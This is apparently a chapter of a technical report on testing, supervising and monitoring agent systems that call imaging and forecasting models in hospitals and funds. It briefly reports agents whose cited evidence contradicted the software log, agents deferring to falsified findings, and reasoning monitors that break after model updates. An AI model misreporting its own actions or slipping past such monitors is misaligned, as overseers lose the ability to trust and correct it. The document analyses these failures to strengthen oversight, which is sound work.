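Even if the orchestrator calls the right models with the right inputs and reads every reply correctly, the system can give a wrong answer if the plan doesn't suit the question. One patient in the study by Erdur and colleagues had no visible tumour on two successive scans. The agents correctly measured a volume of zero, but in every arrangement of every model they wrongly reported a complete response to treatment. The expert classified the case as stable disease, because nothing had changed since the earlier scan.

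The argument therefore also depends on the premise that correct individual results lead to the right decision. The hospital's pneumothorax classifier can classify every film correctly and still leave a patient with a different emergency at the back of the queue. A perfect volatility forecast can lead to a bad trade if the fund's holdings all fall together and the rule for sizing positions treats each one separately.

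### Testing the same argument in finance

*Structured Agentic Workflows for Financial Time-Series Modeling with LLMs and Reflective Feedback* gives its agent five forecasting models, but it provides much weaker evidence on these premises. Its comparison with two rival agents doesn't isolate what the forecasting models contributed, because the agents differed in other ways too. Forecast error also doesn't measure whether an orchestrator would turn a good forecast into a sensible trade.

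Live trading sounds like the obvious test, since nobody can have seen the outcomes in advance. But trading profit is a very noisy measure of a tool's value. Suppose a fund runs the same agent twice, with and without the forecaster, and records the difference in returns. Dividing the average yearly difference by its standard deviation gives a ratio like the Sharpe ratio. The difference becomes statistically significant when

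ratio × √(years) ≥ about 2.

A ratio of 0.5 would be a useful improvement, but the test would take 16 years to detect it. The forecaster would need a ratio of about 4.9 to show a significant difference in two months. A trading contest of a few weeks can expose an agent that misreads units or ignores its limits, but it can't show that a forecasting tool adds profit.

The fund can learn much more quickly whether its positions carry the intended risk. After 60 trading days, it knows the actual volatility of its gains and losses to within about 9%. That is precise enough to detect an orchestrator that doubles every position, but not one that makes them 12% too large.

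A better experiment would run three copies of the agent on the same days. The first would receive the real forecasts, the second a simple average of past volatility, and the third the real forecasts assigned to the wrong dates. If the first copy controlled risk no better than the second, the forecasting model would be adding nothing. If the first copy did no better than the third, the orchestrator would probably be misusing the forecasts or not using them. The fund could run all three with simulated money before giving the agent real money.

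An imaging result shows why the comparison has to use the same orchestrator throughout. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 67.2% of medical questions correctly without tools. Its accuracy fell to 64.1% when it could call the tools directly, but rose to 71.6% inside their environment, which structures the exchange between model and tools. A forecasting model could likewise improve one trading agent's performance and worsen another's.

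### What a fixed workflow can save of the argument

A developer could accept all of this evidence and reply that the language model was given too much to do. A fixed workflow assigns most of that work to code. Developers specify the inputs each step requires and the outputs it must produce, and code checks both at every interface. If the classifier was tested on frontal films of adults and the workflow accepts only such films, much of the evidence from those tests still applies.

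The arithmetic supports this reply. If three of the four steps become ordinary code that works 99.9% of the time and the fourth stays at 95%, the whole job succeeds about 94.7% of the time instead of 81%. Every step must still succeed, but most of them are now very unlikely to fail.

The imaging studies also give some support. In *MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH*, a tool that outlined lung tumours in a single call raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for locating them from 0.21 to 0.48, and its score for answer and evidence from 0.14 to 0.22. Tools that needed several dependent steps helped much less consistently. On brain tumours, one such tool raised the same model's score for answers from 0.73 to 0.79 but lowered its score for answer and evidence from 0.73 to 0.66. Erdur and colleagues gave their agents many small tools, partly to make the test of planning harder. A product that combined those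 tools into a few larger ones would probably make fewer errors.

The main drawback of a fixed workflow is its inflexibility. The brain MRI study covered tumours before surgery, tumours after surgery and two other tumour types. Scans could be raw or already prepared, and a question could concern one date or several. A fixed workflow for all of these would need up to 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 paths, and one more two-way distinction would double that to 32. Somebody has to write and test each path, and Erdur and colleagues argue that such scripted workflows soon become impossible to maintain. This is much less of a problem for the hospital's queue or the fund's sizing rule, which may need only a handful of paths.

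A fixed workflow also leaves some assumptions unverified. The specialised model can still be wrong on a film that passes every check, and a language model that fills in a slot or writes the final summary can still make mistakes. The plan itself can also be wrong, even if the workflow carries it out correctly. For example, a workflow could include a rule that labels every tumour volume of zero a complete response.

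Evidence about the individual components can therefore provide most of the assurance for a narrow workflow whose checks match the original studies. The whole system still needs testing, but the test can be smaller than for an agent that chooses its own steps.

### What a system test has to add

The test should start from the kind of request that users make and end with the decision. For the hospital, it could measure how long patients with a pneumothorax wait, including those whose films the system failed to process. For the fund, it could measure how far each day's actual risk differs from the risk the fund chose. Leaving out runs that stopped before finishing would make an unreliable system look good.

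The number of test runs limits how low a failure rate the test can establish. If a system has no serious failures in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true rate of serious failure is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 runs without a serious failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. An automated decision made thousands of times a month needs closer to 3,000 test runs.

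Some cases also need to be run several times. If an agent fails on a case 20% of the time, one run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and three runs have a 51% chance. Repeating a case shows only how much the agent's behaviour varies on that case, so a test needs many different cases, with repeats on at least a sample of them.

Rare faults take too long to occur naturally, so testers should inject them by replacing a tool's input or output with a faulty one, then record whether the system detects the fault.

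| Fault | At the hospital | At the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong subject | Another patient's film | Another company's prices |
| Old data | The patient's previous exam | A price history that ends last week |
| No reply | The classifier times out | The forecaster returns an empty field |
| Plausible wrong reply | Scores for two conditions change places | An annual volatility replaces a daily one |

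The system passes a fault-injection test if it stops, reports the problem and leaves the imaging queue or trading position unchanged. If the imaging model doesn't reply, an orchestrator that can read images might interpret the image on its own, which would replace the validated model with an untested one. If 5% of real runs contain a fault and the system misses 40% of injected faults, about 2% of its results will come from runs with an undetected fault, assuming that real faults are as easy to detect as injected ones.

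Saha and colleagues similarly added duplicates, irrelevant files and wrong labels to hospitals' image folders. In the skin cancer test, GPT-4.1 removed 97% of the duplicates when given explicit instructions, but it matched only 61% of disease labels to the right category. Success at catching one kind of fault is weak evidence of success at catching another, so testers need to report each kind separately.

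Finally, an auditor has to examine the steps between the request and the decision, even in runs with correct answers. GPT-5.5 scored 0.55 on the lung task for its answers but 0.03 when the evidence also had to be right, so a test of answers alone would have missed most of the problem. The auditor should use the software's own log of calls, inputs and outputs, because the agent's explanation may not match it. In another MedFlowBench case, an agent cited one type of MRI scan when the log showed that the software had displayed a different type. At the fund, the log should contain the exact price history, the forecast with its unit, and the calculation of the position. The auditor can then tell whether a bad trade came from the forecaster, its input or the orchestrator's reading of the reply, and the fund can fix the part that failed.

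## Automated decisions and human review

A complete log lets a fund find out why it made a bad trade, but only afterwards. A person's ability to stop the trade depends on how much the platform is allowed to do before someone reviews its actions.

### Four degrees of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation since Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles (*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, 2026). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five levels based on the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only watch and switch the agent off. Four levels are enough for tools that read scans or forecast prices.

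A system informs if it supplies a result and a person decides what to do about it. It recommends if it proposes a specific action that a person must approve first. It acts under supervision if it goes ahead without approval while someone watches and can stop or undo the action in time. It acts alone if nobody can stop or undo the action in time.

| Decision | Degree | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
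| Reordering the reading queue | Acting under supervision | A radiologist can open any film out of turn |
| Signing off normal X-rays | Acting alone | Nobody looks at the film unless a doctor asks |
| Suggesting a trade | Recommending | A trader approves or rejects it |
| Sizing a position automatically | Acting alone, or under supervision if a risk manager can halt orders in time | The risk manager watches the total position |

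The degree of automation depends on the decision, not just the product. For example, a classifier can reorder a radiologist's queue automatically but only inform the diagnosis, because the radiologist still reads every film.

A system can become more autonomous without any change to its software. If a trader approves every suggestion within two seconds, the fund is in effect trading automatically. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" among the problems that designers of approval-based agents have to solve.

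### The probability at which to act

Suppose a classifier gives a probability p that a patient has a pneumothorax, and the software can move the film to the front of the queue or leave it where it is. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each compared with the right choice for that patient. Moving the film is a mistake only if there is no pneumothorax, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Leaving it has an expected cost of pM. Moving the film is therefore the better choice when

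(1 − p)F < pM, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A score of 0.04 would then justify moving the film, even though there is a 96% chance that the patient has no pneumothorax.

If the decision is instead whether to insert a chest drain, a miss might be only three times as harmful as a false alarm, because a needless drain can injure the patient. The threshold then rises to 25%, and the same score of 0.04 is far too low to act on.

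The right threshold depends on how harmful a miss would be compared with a false alarm. Neither the X-ray nor the score contains that information, so an orchestrator that receives only the score can't work out the threshold. If it counts anything above 0.5 as positive, it treats the two errors as equally harmful, which almost nobody would accept for a pneumothorax. A language model could make up a plausible ratio, but it would then be setting a clinical policy that no one at the hospital had approved. It is better for clinicians to agree on the harms of each action and for code to apply the resulting thresholds.

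The formula requires a calibrated probability for the patients in question. It also assumes that the harms and benefits of each decision are fixed, which isn't quite true when films wait in a queue. If a 2% threshold flags 20 of 30 films, a flagged film may wait behind 19 others and lose most of the benefit of being flagged. The hospital would then have to raise the threshold or rank the films by probability.

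### Sizing a position

A trading platform often has to decide how much to buy rather than whether to act. For example, a fund with $100 million of capital might target an annual volatility of 10%, which gives it a risk budget of $10 million a year. It invests in a single asset, borrowing if necessary, and sets the size of its position by dividing the budget by the model's volatility forecast. If the model forecasts 5%, the fund buys $200 million of the asset. If the true volatility is 10%, a typical yearly move is $20 million, or 20% of the fund's capital, which is twice the target.

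Suppose the fund now caps the position at 1.25 times its capital.

| Forecast volatility | True volatility | Position without cap | Fund's volatility without cap | Position with cap | Fund's volatility with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | $200m | 10% | $125m | 6.25% |
| 5% | 10% | $200m | 20% | $125m | 12.5% |
| 5% | 20% | $200m | 40% | $125m | 25% |
| 10% | 20% | $100m | 20% | $100m | 20% |

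In the example, the cap reduces the fund's volatility from 20% to 12.5%. It works whatever caused the low forecast, because it depends only on the fund's capital. The drawback, shown in the first row, is that the fund takes less risk than intended when a forecast of 5% is right. The cap also has no effect on forecasts above 8%, so it doesn't help when the forecast is 10% and actual volatility is 20%, as in the last row.

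A cap on the whole fund is also too loose to catch many errors in a single holding. When the orchestrator treated a daily volatility as an annual one, it bought nearly $160 million of one company's shares instead of $10 million. A fund-wide cap of $125 million would still have allowed 12.5 times the intended amount. The fund needs a separate limit on each holding, perhaps $15 million.

### How reviewers respond to wrong advice

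The usual safeguard for such decisions is a person who checks them. Its main weakness is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (October 2026) tested trainee doctors on breast images. Wrong AI estimates significantly reduced the accuracy of their decisions about patient management, but did not significantly reduce the accuracy of their image grading. In 19.4% of the cases they graded correctly, the trainees still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. A platform that asks a doctor only to confirm the finding could therefore miss the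 AI's most harmful effect, which is on the management decision. The experiment was a simulation, and experienced doctors might resist wrong estimates more than trainees did.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports in its title both a benefit and a harm, and a lung pathology trial shows how the two can coexist. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Of the 5,264 diagnoses made with AI, 32 (0.6%) were less accurate than those made without it, and improvements were more common.

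But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those 5,264 cases, so the pathologists had few chances to follow bad advice. They gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 93 of the 120. Without AI, they had already been wrong in 81 of those 93 and right in 12. So pathologists working alone had been right in at most 39 of the 120 cases, and they switched to the AI's wrong answer in 12 of these, or at least 31%. The low rate of harm was due more to the model's accuracy than to pathologists rejecting its errors.

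In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI two weeks later. They relied on the AI more under time pressure and when they were more confident in their decisions. More experienced participants seemed to rely on it less.

The clearest estimate of the effect comes from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In practice, radiologists might soon stop trusting a tool that was wrong this often, so the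 results show how strong the bias can be rather than how strong it usually is.

Explanations don't necessarily stop biased AI advice from misleading human reviewers. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which such advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### When review helps

Let e be the share of the system's answers that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Review reduces the number of errors when

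e × c > (1 − e) × f.

The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for a human reviewer to improve on it. If 10% of the system's answers are wrong and the reviewer corrects half of them, review improves accuracy only if the reviewer wrongly changes fewer than about 5.6% of the right answers. If only 2% are wrong and the reviewer still corrects half, that limit falls to about 1%.

The trials in *AI Consilium* are consistent with this. In a 2026 trial, doctors received an AI opinion either before or after forming their own. Both arrangements worked better than conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than using the AI alone. Dropping the reviewer on this basis would be a mistake if the AI's rare errors are severe, since the formula counts every error equally. A doctor who seldom improves a diagnosis may still catch a severe error, such as a film that belongs to another patient.

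Reviewers can be more likely to correct an AI's error than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second radiologist checked a first reading by either AI or a person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was AI. Final accuracy was still lower with AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

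Experience helps, but experienced doctors can still need support. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* notes that junior doctors stand to gain most from a correct alert and lose most from a wrong one. In its data, however, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases.

A hospital can measure c and f. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting the changes in each direction. Recording the first decision also makes the clinician commit to a view before seeing the AI's. This process takes longer, so a busy department might use it only for a random sample of cases.

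A trader reviewing a financial forecast can improve it if they know something the price history doesn't include, such as a takeover announced an hour ago. Code is better suited to checking an order's unit, date and size, because a tired person may miss errors.

Giving the review to another AI doesn't remove the problem of deference. The pilot study *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) gave imaging agents false findings after they had stated their own view. How readily they deferred depended on the supposed source of the finding, though by the paper's own account the comparison of sources was not entirely clean.

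### Signing off normal X-rays

With automatic sign-off, no person reviews the films that the software classifies as normal. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies of software that could do this. Sensitivity for abnormal films was 97.8%. Specificity was 94.8%, but its interval ran from 53.0% to 99.7%. Only two of the studies were prospective.

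To judge a sign-off, a hospital needs to know what proportion of the films classed as normal are actually abnormal. The last column of the table gives this rate, calculated from the counts in the review.

| Setting | Films | Classed as normal | Abnormal films among them | Sensitivity | Abnormal per 1,000 classed as normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population, Russia | 575,549 | 315,491 | 290 | 99.9% | 0.9 |
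| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 1,010,825 | 1,011 | 66.7% | 1.0 |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 936,252 | 749 | 96.2% | 0.8 |
| Hospitals, Denmark | 1,529 | 130 | 10 | 99.1% | 77 |

The Indian software missed a third of the abnormal films, but so few films were abnormal that only one sign-off in a thousand would have been wrong. In the Danish hospitals, 72% of films were abnormal, so software that caught 99.1% of them would still have been wrong in one sign-off in 13. The Danish study defined "normal" strictly, excluding even long-standing changes, so the abnormalities in some of the ten missed films may have been harmless.

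A similar problem arises with pneumothorax. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes an emergency department where 99.7% of the AI's negative answers for pneumothorax were right, but only four of 346 patients had one, and the AI missed one of the four.

The Russian study deserves particular scrutiny because it is the only large one under real working conditions, and Vasilev also led it. By its counts, there were no false alarms and 45% of the films were abnormal, whereas the usual share is 1% to 20%, according to the review. Perhaps the researchers rechecked only the films that the software called normal and counted all the others as abnormal. If 10% of the films were actually abnormal, 290 misses would mean a sensitivity of 99.5%. If 1% were, it would be about 95%. The rate of 0.9 per 1,000 doesn't depend on the share of abnormal films.

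Vasilev and colleagues' conclusion that such systems are ready for clinical practice goes further than their evidence, since they rate five of the 11 studies as having a high risk of bias. The comparison with human readers does support the software. In a chest X-ray study covered by *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, raters identified missed findings in 18.5% of assessments of AI reports and 17.8% of assessments of radiologists' reports. Those reports covered abnormal as well as normal films.

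The action threshold gives a rough test of when automatic sign-off is worthwhile on average. If one sign-off in a thousand misses an abnormality that a radiologist would have caught, such a miss must cost less than a thousand times as much as a radiologist's reading. At the Danish rate, the limit would be 13 times the cost of a reading.

Setting the software to miss fewer abnormal X-rays also reduces the work it saves. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that settings with a sensitivity above 99% had a specificity of 28% to 67%, so radiologists would still read between a third and nearly three-quarters of the normal X-rays. Some patients also need further tests even when their X-ray is normal. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan, but software that analyses only the image can't take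 those symptoms into account.

At the time of their paper, British rules required a human to sign each report. The Lithuanian company Oxipit (2026) has sold a certified product for autonomous sign-off since 2022 and claims a sensitivity of 99.9% for it.

Once radiologists stop reading the films that AI has called normal, nobody comes across the software's mistakes in routine work. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of these films. The sample has to be large, because if one normal result in 1,000 is wrong, a hospital that checks 1,000 films still has a 37% chance of finding no error. The sample also gives radiologists normal films to read. If they saw only abnormal ones, they might lose their sense of what normal looks like.

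### Limits, stops and second reads

Some controls work even if the model, the orchestrator and the reviewer are all wrong. The losses that Knight Capital, an American broker, suffered in one morning of trading show why these controls have to run in code. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the losses to a faulty software update, and no forecasting model was at fault.

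Knight had eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In July 2012 a technician failed to copy new code to one of them, and no one checked. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had switched it on. When the market opened on 1 August, the old function started and kept sending orders, because it no longer received the count of shares already bought or sold. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and $3.15 billion it had sold short, and lost more than $460 million.

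A pre-trade limit blocks an order before it reaches the market. An SEC rule already required brokers to have controls that block orders above set capital limits, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and duplicate orders. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to the software that sent the orders. At that morning's average pace, the position would have passed $2 million in under a second.

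Knight Capital relied on people to watch its positions. Senior staff saw positions growing in one account when the market opened, but their screen didn't show the account's limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Human supervision can't work if harm builds up faster than a person can understand it. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule.

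An agent platform could repeat Knight's error on a smaller scale. If the confirmation for a buy order gets lost and the orchestrator resends it, the fund buys twice as much as it intended. Code can prevent this by giving each intended trade a unique number and blocking any second order with the same number.

A kill switch stops all new actions at once. Knight Capital had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the software while it traded. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. A fund should let code trigger the switch, for example when orders sent exceed orders approved, and decide in advance who may turn trading back on. The switch doesn't remove existing positions, so the fund also needs a plan for closing them.

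A hospital that lets software sign off films has to plan for how radiologists will read those films if it switches the software off. If the software signs off 42% of films, the average in Vasilev and colleagues' review, switching it off suddenly gives radiologists about 73% more films to read. Without spare staff, managers will hesitate to do it.

A mandatory second read is the nearest medical equivalent of a pre-trade limit. The rule for which cases get one should depend on something other than the model's score, such as the patient's symptoms or a random draw, because otherwise a confident wrong score would cancel the check that might have caught it. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* summarises the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which AI replaced the second radiologist. Cancer detection did not fall, but 38% more cases needed further discussion,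 which offset part of the work saved.

### Reversible actions and Zillow Offers

An error does less harm when the resulting action is easy to undo. A hospital can restore a queue's order in a moment, although it can't give back the time a patient has already waited. It can withdraw a sign-off only until the patient goes home reassured. A fund can sell a heavily traded share within minutes, at some cost. A house takes months to sell, which made forecasts hard to rely on at Zillow Offers.

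Zillow, an American property website, bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. According to a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire, this depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead, and the company's target range for the economics of each home was plus or minus 2%. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Zillow Group (2021) then lowered the value of its unsold homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more than it now expected to get for them, and announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed home prices, which he said were far less predictable than the company had expected. Zillow lost an average of about $25,000 per home sold, before interest, according to The Real Deal's *zillow reports 880m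 loss on failed home flipping business* (2022).

Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives a median error of 2.65% for its public valuation model on homes listed for sale and 7.26% on other homes. The model estimates current value, so errors in forecasts several months ahead were probably larger. But inaccuracy on individual homes can't by itself explain a loss of this size. If each forecast had a typical error of 10%, independent of the rest, the average error over 9,680 homes would be about 0.1%. Most of the loss must have come from an error shared across the homes, such as a wrong forecast for the whole market.

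Adverse selection may also have contributed. An owner who knows that the basement floods will accept an offer that ignores this, while an owner whose house is better than the model estimates will refuse. A company whose model is right on average across all homes will then pay too much for the ones it buys. A test on all homes would not reveal this, because which homes the company buys depends on its offers.

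A fixed cap on how many unsold homes Zillow could hold would have limited the loss from either cause. Zillow could not have kept buying three times as many homes as it sold, regardless of the forecast's confidence level.

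## Drift, updates and feedback after release

A system that passed every test before release can still go wrong later. The relation between its inputs and the outcomes can change, for example when house prices stop following the patterns a model learned. The inputs themselves can also change, someone can replace a component, or the system's own use can change the data.

| What changes | Imaging example | Finance example |
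|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A new scanner produces larger images with thinner slices | A share that used to move 1% a day starts to move 4% |
| The relation between inputs and outcomes | A new virus causes hazy patches that used to suggest a bacterial infection | A central bank stops defending its exchange rate, so a calm past no longer means calm days ahead |
| A component | The supplier replaces the mammography model | A new orchestrator asks for a five-day forecast instead of a one-day forecast |
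| The data, through the system's own use | Radiologists who trust the model repeat its misses in their reports | Funds sell when the forecast rises, and prices move more |

Drift can change the distribution of inputs, P(x), or the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y | x). A hospital can detect the first change from its images alone, but it needs diagnoses to detect the second. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes a separate statistical test for each, and another for performance. The performance test matters because a model may still perform well on images that look different.

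### New scanners and missing images

Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, runs 17 imaging algorithms of its own more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes failures in their use. In one case, an algorithm that maps nerve fibres in the brain stopped receiving scans because someone had changed the text description attached to them, which no longer matched the routing rules. Staff noticed because the weekly count of runs fell to zero.

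Another algorithm, which outlines arteries in the neck and brain, often failed on scans from a new type of CT scanner. Some runs lasted over an hour before failing, so waiting for them took longer than doing the work by hand. Specialists took a median of 44 minutes per case without the algorithm's outline and 19 minutes when starting from it. Staff traced the failures to large images and thin slices, and changed the routing rules to exclude most such scans.

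Mayo's router follows fixed rules, so a missing image is fairly easy to spot. A language model that can't match a scan to one tool may send it to another, which would leave the total number of runs unchanged. A platform therefore needs to count each tool's runs separately.

Input changes can also make a model's results worse while it keeps running. *The impact of updated imaging software* found that some machine-learning models for breast cancer still performed well with new ultrasound software and others did not. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 systems, which is most of the systems in the UK's screening programme. It found a range of software versions, settings and dose levels, but didn't measure how these affect AI. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* compared performance across three devices and found that giving each device its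 own threshold cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. A hospital can make that correction without retraining the model.

### Monitoring when outcomes arrive late

An interval cancer may appear up to two years after a normal mammogram. By the time a hospital can count these cancers, its supplier may have replaced the model that missed them. Until it has that count, the hospital has to rely on indirect signs of the model's performance.

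A hospital can check a model's inputs without knowing the patients' diagnoses. Mayo's software sends an alert when an unfamiliar scanner model appears or when a measurement such as slice thickness falls outside its previous range. A hospital can also track the share of films that the model flags. These checks show that something has changed, but not whether the model's answers are still right.

Expert review of a random sample can show that, but as with signed-off films, the sample has to be large to catch rare misses. Searching the records for patients who needed a chest drain within two days of a negative result for pneumothorax would find misses with far less work. This search would leave out patients who needed no drain or went to another hospital, so a random sample is still useful.

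Another option is to have other models check each case. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, used several models to sort a commercial product's answers by confidence, without access to its internal workings. They tested this on 2,919 imaging studies. Such a check is weaker if the models share the product's mistakes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that using a model's answers as substitute labels can spread bias if the answers are wrong.

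Many hospitals do much less than this. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring often relies on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm.

### Monitoring when outcomes arrive quickly but with noise

The fund learns the next day's return almost immediately, but a single return is weak evidence about the quality of a volatility forecast. A rolling backtest compares forecasts with returns each day over a recent window, such as the last 250 trading days. Counting the days when losses exceed a 1% loss limit makes poor use of this window because it ignores the size of the returns on all the other days.

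A better check uses all the returns. It divides each return r by that day's forecast volatility σ̂, squares the result and averages over n days:

S = (1/n) Σ (rₜ / σ̂ₜ)².

If the forecasts are right and the average return is near zero, S should be close to 1. For normally distributed returns, the standard error of S is √(2/n), or about 0.09 for 250 days. Forecasts that are 12% too low raise S to 1/0.88² = 1.29. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect this error about 90% of the time, compared with 56% for the exceedance count. The true advantage is smaller because real returns have more extreme days than normally distributed returns would.

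A 250-day window is slow to reveal a fault. If the forecasts went wrong ten weeks ago, only 50 of its days include the faulty forecasts. A 60-day window reveals a fault sooner, but its standard error is 0.18, so the fund must accept more false alarms or miss more faults. The fund can use the same rolling window to check how often outcomes fall within the model's 90% range.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued as SR 26-2, describes backtesting and continued monitoring as sound practice for suppliers' models as well as a bank's own. If a model's errors persistently exceed the bank's limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

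### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a hospital makes 170 checks a week, covering ten measures for each of 17 algorithms. It raises an alarm when a measure is too many standard deviations from its usual value. The table assumes that the measures are independent and normally distributed.

| Alarm limit | False alarms a week | Average time to detect a shift of 1.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
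| 2 standard deviations | 7.7 | 3 weeks |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.5 | 15 weeks |

If each false alarm takes four hours to investigate, the tighter limit takes up about 31 hours of staff time a week. Staff may also stop responding to alarms, as happened with the 97 emails at Knight Capital. It makes more sense to set tight limits only where a late alarm could cause serious harm, such as on the share of films the software signs off.

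### ReclAIm

*ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) describes agents that detect when an imaging model's performance declines and retrain it. A master agent directs three others, all running on GPT-4.1. One trains and runs the imaging models, another compares their results on new images with their original test results, and the third retrains a model if any measure has fallen by more than 5%.

Retraining on new images can make a model forget what it learned from old ones. ReclAIm limits this by penalising changes to the model's weights:

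total loss = loss on the new images + λ × distance of the new weights from the old ones.

A larger λ keeps the model closer to its original version. This method doesn't need the original training images, which a hospital may not have.

Tzanis and Klontzas tested the system with 18 models on five public collections of MRI, CT and X-ray images. It raised an alarm for eight models and retrained them. The table shows the accuracy of three.

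| Model and task | Original test | New images | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, COVID-19 on CT | 91.5% | 60.0% | 91.7% |
| InceptionV3, enlarged heart on X-ray | 83.2% | 74.1% | 82.8% |
| EfficientNet, brain tumours on MRI | 96.5% | 96.1% | 96.4% |

In 60 repeat runs, the agents chose the right tool and arguments every time, although the prompts specified the files and tasks in detail.

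The evidence that ReclAIm detects drift is much weaker. Only the heart X-rays were in date order, and two of the four models tested on them triggered alarms. The other 14 models received new images drawn at random from the same collections as their test images. Six of these models also triggered alarms, although nothing had changed over time.

The brain tumour model's precision for one tumour type fell from 99.5% to 94.1%, enough to trigger an alarm, even though its average precision across all three types rose. With about a dozen measures per model, one of them will often fall by 5% by chance.

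The COVID-19 model's drop to 60% was unlikely to be due to chance. Three other models scored at least 93% on the same images, so the problem was probably in how this model had been trained or run. Retraining restored its accuracy, but nobody found the cause. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* criticises most correction methods for leaving the cause unidentified.

On the new images, the heart model found 95.5% of one class but only 51.7% of the other. This could mean that its threshold was wrong, in which case a smaller repair, moving the threshold, might have been enough.

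ReclAIm also needs correct labels for the new images, and hospitals often lack these labels or receive them late. Tzanis and Klontzas did not directly test whether retraining made the models worse on old cases, or compare the agents with an ordinary script. They present ReclAIm as a prototype and want people to approve its updates.

*Robust by Design* (Daouk, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for kidney tissue that allows no performance measure to fall by more than 5% during retraining. In testing, AUC stayed at about 0.92 and accuracy at about 89%. A limit like this should apply to the total fall from the original model, because ten updates that each lost 4% relative to the one before would reduce accuracy from 89% to 59%.

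### Who validates the monitor

A monitor can miss problems and raise false alarms, so someone has to measure how often it does each. A hospital can use fault injection here too, for example with images from an excluded scanner. It should also feed the monitor normal batches to measure the false alarm rate. Someone other than the monitor's developers should run these tests.

An update can also break the monitor. *Recursive Governance* (2026) considers a monitor that compares an agent's reasoning with a stored record of normal reasoning. When the supplier changes the language model, that record no longer describes normal behaviour. The monitor may then raise false alarms or, worse, appear to work when it can no longer distinguish normal reasoning from abnormal. The paper proposes suspending the agent until revalidation produces a new record.

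If the monitor and the orchestrator run on the same language model, one update can damage both. Checks that don't use a language model can reduce this risk without an endless chain of monitors, each checking the last. Simple code can count runs and compare forecasts with returns, and a radiologist can read a random sample of scans without seeing any model's answer. A monitor that only alerts people also needs less evidence that it works than one that retrains a model by itself.

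### When an update improves the average

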